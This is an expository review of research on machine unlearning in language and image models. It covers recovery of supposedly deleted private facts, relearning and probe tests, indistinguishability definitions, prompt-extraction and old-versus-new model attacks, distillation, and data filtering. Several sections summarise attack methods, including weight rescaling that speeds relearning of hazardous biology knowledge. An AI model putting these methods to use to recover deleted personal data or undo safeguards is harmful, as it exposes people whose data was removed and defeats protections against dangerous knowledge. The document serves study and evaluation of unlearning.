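In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested for private facts after unlearning without changing the weights further, so the test itself couldn't teach the model anything. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number, and trained two language models with seven and eight billion weights until both reproduced every answer. They then applied five unlearning methods to selected facts and examined which characters the edited models assigned high probability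 at each position in the answer.

One method combined gradient ascent with a KL term that preserved the model's behaviour on the retain set. When asked for a forgotten postcode, the edited model wrote nonsense, and it scored 100% on forgetting. Canadian postcodes alternate between letters and digits, so Hu and colleagues considered only the characters that could appear at each position. The correct character was nearly always the least likely, and they used this ranking to recover about 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes.

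Gradient ascent explains the pattern because it lowers the probability of the right character without doing the same to the other characters. The right character ends up at the bottom of the ranking, where it is as easy to identify as it was at the top. Similarly, if a discriminator is always wrong, reversing its answer gives the label.

The 97% is closer to a share of characters than of complete postcodes, because the study scored each postcode by its share of correct characters. The forget set also contained only five people's postcodes. Still, random characters would be right only about 7% of the time, so a model that had never seen the postcodes should score about 93% on forgetting, not 100%. Hu and colleagues also trained a control model without the forgotten facts. The same test left its postcode score unchanged, so knowing the format of a postcode can't account for the recovery.

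Another method trained the model to reply with a refusal such as "I don't know". When the test ruled out refusals, the right answer was often still the most likely one. The table gives the forgetting scores of the seven-billion-parameter model, where 100% means every answer was completely wrong.

| Fact | Ordinary answers | Refusals ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
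| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent as a removal method and refusal training as a suppression method. They argue that data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. On these private facts, both methods left most of the content recoverable, even though gradient ascent is meant to remove it.

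NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent, resisted recovery better. Choosing the most likely permitted characters hardly changed its score. Hu and colleagues then listed the model's most probable postcodes. In lists of ten or more, the closest candidate was nearer to the true postcode than the closest of equally many random ones. This is evidence that the weights retain a trace of the postcode, but an attacker would still have to know which candidate was closest.

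These tests require access to the model's probabilities, which someone using a chat window may not have. In the tests, the training settings that resisted recovery often damaged the model's general abilities. Rounding the weights to lower precision recovered little on its own, although it had restored forgotten knowledge on other benchmarks.

### Image classes that stay together

In image classifiers, images of a forgotten class can still have similar representations, forming a cluster, even though the network never labels them correctly. Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, found such clusters after several kinds of unlearning. Ordinary relearning on a few forgotten images mostly failed to restore the class. They then averaged the representations of a few forgotten images and checked whether other images of the class were close to that average. This restored much of the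 lost accuracy, sometimes from a single image. Ha and colleagues conclude that the failure of the ordinary tests "does not imply safety".

A surviving cluster doesn't prove that the network still holds what it learned about the forbidden class, though. A network trained to tell cats from lorries may also group photographs of a class it has never seen, and methods that learn new classes from a few examples depend on this. Researchers therefore need to compare the cluster with what a control network, retrained without the forbidden class, would produce.

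Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made this kind of comparison. They trained ten control networks, each from a different random seed, on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, and compared them with networks that had unlearned that class. In the relearning test, they trained each network on five images of the class and counted the passes it needed to correctly label 90% of new images of that class. In a separate test, they froze each network and trained a linear probe on its representations of all ten classes.

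The table includes four of the methods tested. SSD weakens the weights that matter most to the forget set, POUR-D edits the representation, and Amnesiac is an early method from 2021. Before relearning, all four had reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to nearly zero.

| Network | Probe accuracy, forgotten class | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
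|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 45.1% | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 70.2% | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D are the clearest cases of hidden content. Where models treated with these methods recovered the content, they did so faster than any control and remained much more accurate on the other classes. Their probe results also suggest that the content was hidden.

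SCRUB recovered the forgotten class fastest, but by then it got every image of the other classes wrong. It had probably begun to give nearly every image the forgotten label, which would score well on the forgotten class without any memory of it. Its probe accuracy was close to the control's. With Amnesiac, a probe could still pick out the class far more accurately than in a control, but relearning never restored it. Judged by relearning alone, Amnesiac would have seemed the safest of the four methods. These results are rough because each method had only three runs, and Yong and colleagues limit their conclusions to forgetting whole classes in image models.

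### JensUn: a method that resisted relearning

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on the other side. Its method, JensUn, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the quantity an ideal discriminator measures. It needs no discriminator because it calculates the divergence directly from the model's output probabilities. It compares these with a target that puts all the probability on the next token of "No idea" for forget questions, and with the original model's probabilities for retain questions.

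The main experiments used a Llama model with three billion weights and 100 forget questions about five historical events, including the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. Singh and colleagues asked each question in 15 paraphrases, both alone and after unrelated questions with their answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every reply was wrong. The original model gave at least one correct reply for 76% of the facts.

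The next table gives the percentage of facts the model could still state correctly after each stage. Relearning used either unrelated general knowledge or the retain set, which covers events similar to the forgotten ones. KL-Div trains toward the same "No idea" target as JensUn but uses the KL divergence, and GradDiff combines gradient ascent with an ordinary loss on the retain set.

| Method | Unlearning updates | Before relearning | After unrelated facts | After the retain set |
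|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 200 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| GradDiff | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 200 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| KL-Div | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Singh and colleagues also ran a version of the independent-facts test. They retrained the JensUn model on the forget questions about two of the events and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 updates, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model knew about 76% of these 60 facts, as it did overall, then about a fifth of the facts it had known came back. Some of the nine may have been lucky guesses, since the scoring gave the model about 30 attempts at each question. Of the 20 Salem questions, training on 2 recovered none of the other 18, training on 5 recovered 1 of the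 other 15, and training on 10 recovered 1 of the other 10. Rounding the weights did not bring back any of the forgotten content.

The fixed target can't fully explain this resistance, because KL-Div uses the same target and most of its forgotten facts came back. Refusal training also taught fixed replies, and it left private facts easy to recover. Longer training clearly helped JensUn. After 200 updates it withstood the retain set no better than RMU, with 23% recovery, but after 400 updates recovery fell to 3%. Doubling the training did almost nothing for the other three methods, so longer training isn't enough alone either.

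That makes the divergence the leading explanation, although KL-Div and JensUn also ran with different settings. KL-Div used less than a third of JensUn's learning rate and half the weight on the forget loss, so it may have changed the model less. Singh and colleagues tuned each method separately for the best balance between forgetting and general ability, and KL-Div did more damage at higher learning rates.

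They explain the damage by comparing gradients. If q is the probability the model gives to the next token of the target, the gradient with respect to the scores, added up over the vocabulary without regard to sign, is

KL divergence: 2(1 − q)

Jensen–Shannon divergence: q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

At the start of unlearning, the model is very unlikely to reply "No idea", so q is tiny. For q = 0.001, the first expression is 2.0 and the second is 0.007. KL-Div therefore pushes hardest at the start, before the retain loss has begun to counteract it. JensUn pushes weakly at first and hardest when q is about a third. After unlearning, a judge rated JensUn's answers to general prompts almost as highly as the original model's, with a win rate of 0.48, where 0.5 would be equal. KL-Div's win rate was 0.36.

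This argument explains why JensUn does little damage, but not directly why the facts don't come back. Plausibly, a gentler loss allows a higher learning rate and more updates, and the extra training makes the forgetting last. Running KL-Div at JensUn's learning rate and weighting, even if that damages the model, and then repeating the relearning tests would help show whether the extra training or the loss itself makes the difference.

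JensUn's forget loss also acts only on outputs, so it doesn't directly penalise content in the earlier layers. In a version trained without paraphrases, adding the first few characters of the answer to the question as a hint recovered no facts, which counts against the idea that the model merely learned to open with a refusal. A stricter test would be to rule out refusals and examine the remaining probabilities, as Hu and colleagues did, or to train content decoders on the hidden layers.

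### Failed attempts as a bound on cost

A successful recovery sets an upper limit on the effort needed to bring the content back, while a failed one sets a lower limit only for the method tried. The JensUn result shows that this form of relearning needs more than 1,000 updates to bring back most of the 60 facts. Another method might take less effort, and a claim that the facts were deleted has to hold even for the easiest possible method.

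Amnesiac, for instance, withstood relearning but not a linear probe. Small samples add to the uncertainty, since recovering 0 of 18 facts is still compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 15%.

A test can also fail because it is too weak to revive anything. One can rule this out by trying the test on a model known to have kept the content. JensUn's results pass this check, because the same relearning raised GradDiff and KL-Div from 1% or 2% to between 40% and 53%.

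The test also needs a comparison with a model that never learned the facts. For JensUn, that would mean pretraining Llama again without any text about the five events. If that model also answered 9 of the 60 questions after the same 1,000 updates, this test would give no evidence that any of the content had survived JensUn. If it answered only one or two, that would mean some of the content had survived.

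## Comparisons with a model that never learned the content

A relearning test only shows how hard it is to recover the content with the attacks tried so far, and a better attack could make recovery easier. Another view defines deletion as making the edited model indistinguishable from a control retrained without the forget set. Brimhall and colleagues motivate this definition with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training images and labels a new image by looking up the most similar ones. Deleting the forget set from storage leaves exactly the classifier that would have been built without those images, so no test could find a difference.

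This view avoids the earlier objections to fooled discriminators because the comparison is with a model that never learned the content, and the observer can be anyone with a realistic amount of computing power.

### Certified removal and the unlearning game

Training a neural network from different random weights gives a different network each time, so a definition has to compare probabilities. (ε,δ)-unlearning, also called certified removal, requires the following for every set T of possible models:

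P(retraining gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearning gives a model in T) + δ

The same must hold with retraining and unlearning swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, anything that happens in 50% of retraining runs must happen in 45% to 55% of unlearning runs.

Brimhall and colleagues propose a stricter definition, computational unlearning, in the form of a game:

1. An adversary chooses a training set. The company trains a model on it and gives the adversary that model, along with the code for training and unlearning.
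2. The adversary chooses a forget set.
3. The company unlearns the forget set from the original model, and separately trains a control from scratch on the remaining data.
4. The company presents the two models in random order, and the adversary guesses which is the control.

The method passes if no efficient adversary can beat 50% by more than a negligible amount. In the white-box version, the adversary receives the weights of both models. In the black-box version, it can only send them inputs and read their outputs.

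The game used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and two scores. One score comes from a membership attack. Unlearning methods often push this score down too far, so the edited model usually scores lower than the control. The other score is the KL divergence between a candidate's predictions and the original model's, measured on forget images with a little noise added to each. The edited model started as the original, and its predictions tend to stay closer to the original's than the control's do.

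The tests covered SSD, Amnesiac, a "bad teacher" method that imitates an untrained network on the forget set, and certified deep unlearning, which has an (ε,δ) guarantee. With random forget sets, the adversary won more than 60% of the time at every set size, and larger sets made its task easier. When the forget set was a whole class, the adversary always won.

The guarantee of certified deep unlearning didn't prevent detection. With 1,000 forget images, the divergence score identified the edited model every time, at all the noise levels tested. The bound limits how much the edited model can differ from the control, but the difference can still be consistently in one direction, which an adversary with the original model can detect. There should be a noise level between 0.001 and 0.01 at which the two divergence scores match, and this adversary would struggle to tell the models apart there.

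None of these four methods trains against a discriminator. SURE produced weights in one layer that were fairly close to its control's, but an adversary with the original network might still have been able to distinguish the two.

### Why almost nothing passes

If the unlearning method involves no randomness, the adversary can run it on the original model and get an exact copy of the edited one. It can then tell the edited model from the control unless the two are identical, in which case it has to guess. If retraining produces any particular model with probability at most p, the adversary wins with probability at least 1 − p/2. For a neural network trained from random weights, p is practically zero.

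If unlearning and training are both deterministic, the adversary can compute both the unlearned model and the control. The unlearning method can then pass only by producing exactly the model that retraining would, as deletion does for the nearest-neighbour classifier. Brimhall and colleagues classify SSD, Amnesiac and certified removal as deterministic, so these methods cannot pass for ordinary neural networks.

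The theorem also shows a weakness in defining deletion by this game. Suppose the company "unlearns" by retraining from scratch with a fixed random seed. The resulting model is a control that has never processed the woman's page, yet the adversary can run the same code and recognise it every time. So although passing the game is strong evidence of deletion, failing it doesn't show that any content remains. The adversary's success against the four methods is also inconclusive, because an edited model may resemble the original simply from having started with the same weights.

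Randomness alone isn't enough to pass the black-box game. Differential privacy uses the same ε and δ to limit how much any one training example can change the probabilities of a randomised algorithm's outputs. A company could add this kind of noise to every answer and respond to deletion requests by drawing fresh noise without changing the model. Brimhall and colleagues prove that this approach passes only if ε and δ are negligible.

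But the adversary may ask the company to forget the whole training set. The control is then an untrained network, so the company's unchanged model must be indistinguishable from an untrained network and therefore equally useless. For example, with ε = 0.000001 and δ = 0, all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images together could change the probability of any answer by only about 5%.

The proof covers noise added to answers but does not show whether noise added during training would ruin a model in the same way. Capping the number of questions would allow a larger ε, but Brimhall and colleagues consider a cap impractical.

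### Finding out what the company removed

For some requests, the fact that the company removed something is itself sensitive. If a medical assistant answers questions about every patient but refuses to discuss one man's HIV treatment, the refusal suggests that he was treated for HIV.

*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) points out that an adversary may be able to infer what a developer tried to remove even if it cannot recover the knowledge itself. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearning leaves lasting traces in a model's behaviour and internal representations.

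Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, recover the forgotten questions from the edited model's written answers alone. Their attacker has neither the original model nor the forget set, but does have the retained questions. The attack has four stages:

1. It extracts names and question templates, such as "Where was X born?", from the retained questions.
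2. It spends up to 20% of its budget on a broad sample of combinations and records which ones the model refuses.
3. It spends at least 70% on promising combinations. For each name and template, it keeps a probability distribution that shifts with every reply. It draws a random value from each distribution and tries the name and template with the highest values, so uncertain candidates still get a chance.
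4. It asks an equal number of questions about each leading candidate. It then puts the identified names into every template and keeps the questions that the model refuses.

The table averages the results over three language models and three unlearning methods: NPO, DPO and LUNAR, which redirects activations so that the model produces "I don't know"-style responses. The attack correctly identified the subject in every run with one forgotten subject (a name or a pair of names).

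| Benchmark | Questions asked | Share of all combinations | Forgotten questions found | Reported questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 500 | 39% | 86.1% | 68.0% |
| PISTOL | 1,000 | 5.5% | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| TOFU | 5,000 | 0.6% | 87.3% | 57.6% |

After NPO on PISTOL, the models' replies had no overlap with the true answers, but the attack still found 96.1% of the forgotten questions. Roughly a third or more of the questions it reported were false alarms, mostly because unlearning had made the models refuse related questions too.

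The attack depends on the forgotten name also appearing in retained questions. Someone who appeared only on the deleted page would be harder to find than someone whose job or hobbies the model can still answer questions about. When there were two forgotten names, the attack always ranked both at the top but sometimes got the number of forgotten names wrong.

Au and colleagues call for "behavioural indistinguishability", meaning that outsiders can't reliably tell from a model's replies which questions the developer targeted. Varying the wording of refusals probably wouldn't achieve this, since the attack combines evidence from many replies. Refusing more questions would make the model less useful and could still leave a detectable boundary. A retrained control is a natural target because it would treat the woman's name like that of any other person whose address it had never read.

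### When someone keeps the old model

Retraining from scratch with fresh randomness passes the unlearning game, because both candidates are then controls. It can still expose the forgotten data to someone who saved the original model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later published as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, show how to combine the two models. Let p be the old model's probability for a possible next token and p′ the new model's. The attack gives each token the score

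log p′ + w(log p − log p′)

The method picks the highest-scoring token among those to which the old model assigns a reasonably high probability. If w is greater than 1, the score exaggerates whatever changed when the data was removed.

Suppose the next character of the postcode is K. The old model gives K a probability of 0.30 and L a probability of 0.35, while the new model gives them 0.10 and 0.50. Both models give L the higher probability. With w = 2, the score is the logarithm of p²/p′, where p is the old model's probability and p′ is the new model's. The ratio p²/p′ is 0.90 for K and 0.245 for L, so the attack correctly picks K.

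The next table gives the percentage of forgotten passages that each approach completed exactly. For news articles, the attacker knew the first half of each sentence. For the synthetic medical records, the attacker knew details such as the patient's name and date of birth.

| Data and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
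| News, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Medical records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

Retrained models reveal very little about the deleted data by themselves. Most of the exposure comes from the old model, and later edits can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Releasing a retrained model adds to that exposure because people can compare the two and see which of the old model's predictions depended on the deleted data.

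Both models in each pair started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in their fine-tuning. Separately pretrained models might differ in so many unrelated ways that comparing them would be less informative. Adding unrelated training data, up to ten times as much as the company removed, reduced the leak only slightly. Adding noise to the training updates reduced it to about the old model's level, but made the new model severely less useful.

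### Same outputs, different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested whether a model has deleted content once its outputs match those of a control that never learned it. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a control on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the control's next-token probabilities in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero.

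The edited model learned Korean much faster than the control when both were trained on it. A third network, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the control. Arithmetic models that had unlearned multiplication and division showed the same pattern. This is direct evidence that a model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned a skill while its weights still make the skill easy to recover.

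The third network suggests a remedy, which is to apply an ordinary unlearning method to a model and then train a fresh network to copy the edited model's outputs. This process is called distillation. The fresh network learns how the edited model behaves on the training text but doesn't inherit its weights. In the experiments, distilled models resisted relearning much better than the edited models they copied, and some came close to a control.

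Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which damages the edited model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × edited weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. A larger α makes relearning slower but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a control model retrained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

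The results were weaker for a Gemma model with two billion parameters on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. UNDO again slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

Distillation can also copy traces that remain in the outputs. Hu and colleagues found that after gradient ascent, the correct characters of an unlearned postcode were often the least likely ones. A student model trained to match every probability could learn that pattern if the distillation text included prompts about the woman whose postcode it was, but would have little chance to learn it from unrelated text.

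### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to get a model without the content is never to train it on that content. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and performance on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably drop.

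The filtered models resisted 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred updates. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Filtering worked better as models grew, and for the largest models it made learning the medical material 7,000 times less compute-efficient. Developers of biology models already filter their data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, whose training data excludes the genomes of viruses that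 infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

Filtering has to happen before training, so meeting the woman's request would require training an expensive new model. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using content in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models did well on hazardous biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful passage. Similarly, a filtered model with a search tool could find the parish newsletter and read out the postcode.

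Filtering also doesn't reliably prevent toxic behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness.

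### How fast should a control learn?

The working definition of deletion uses the amount of training a control needs to learn the content as its yardstick, but that amount isn't fixed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also used gradient ascent during pretraining to suppress medical knowledge. Their one-billion-weight model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model trained with filtering alone to reach an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. Some of the difference may come from medical text that the filter missed. But if the filter-only model had essentially no medical knowledge, most of the difference must come from gradient ascent making the model harder to teach.

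An attacker can change the speed of learning too. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b. The pairs (1, 1) and (8, 1/8) both give 1, but the effect of a small training step on the output is proportional to a² + b². That is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second, so the second model initially learns about 32 times as fast. The same rescaling works in transformers, because their attention layers multiply "query" vectors by "key" vectors. Scaling the queries by α and the keys by 1/α leaves every output unchanged.

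Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, applied this to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained each version for 293 updates on a benchmark of hazardous biology and averaged the results of three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, unscaled | 58.5% | 45.3% |
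| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, unscaled | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once scaling is taken into account. The table supports a weaker conclusion. Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions, but the filtered model remained six points behind on held-out questions, which are better evidence of recovered knowledge. The comparison also applies a helpful rescaling only to the filtered model. A fair test would use the fastest scaling for each model and run for as many updates as the original attack.

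A smaller experiment by Rosati and colleagues is more troubling for relearning tests. They removed a skill from a tiny BERT model, and the edited versions took an average of 252 updates to relearn it. A model never trained on the skill took about 75, so by this measure the skill seemed fully removed. But rescaling one of the edited models cut its relearning time from 280 updates to 25 without changing its outputs or representations before retraining. Slow relearning is therefore evidence of deletion only if the tester has also looked for simple ways to speed it up in both the edited model and the control.
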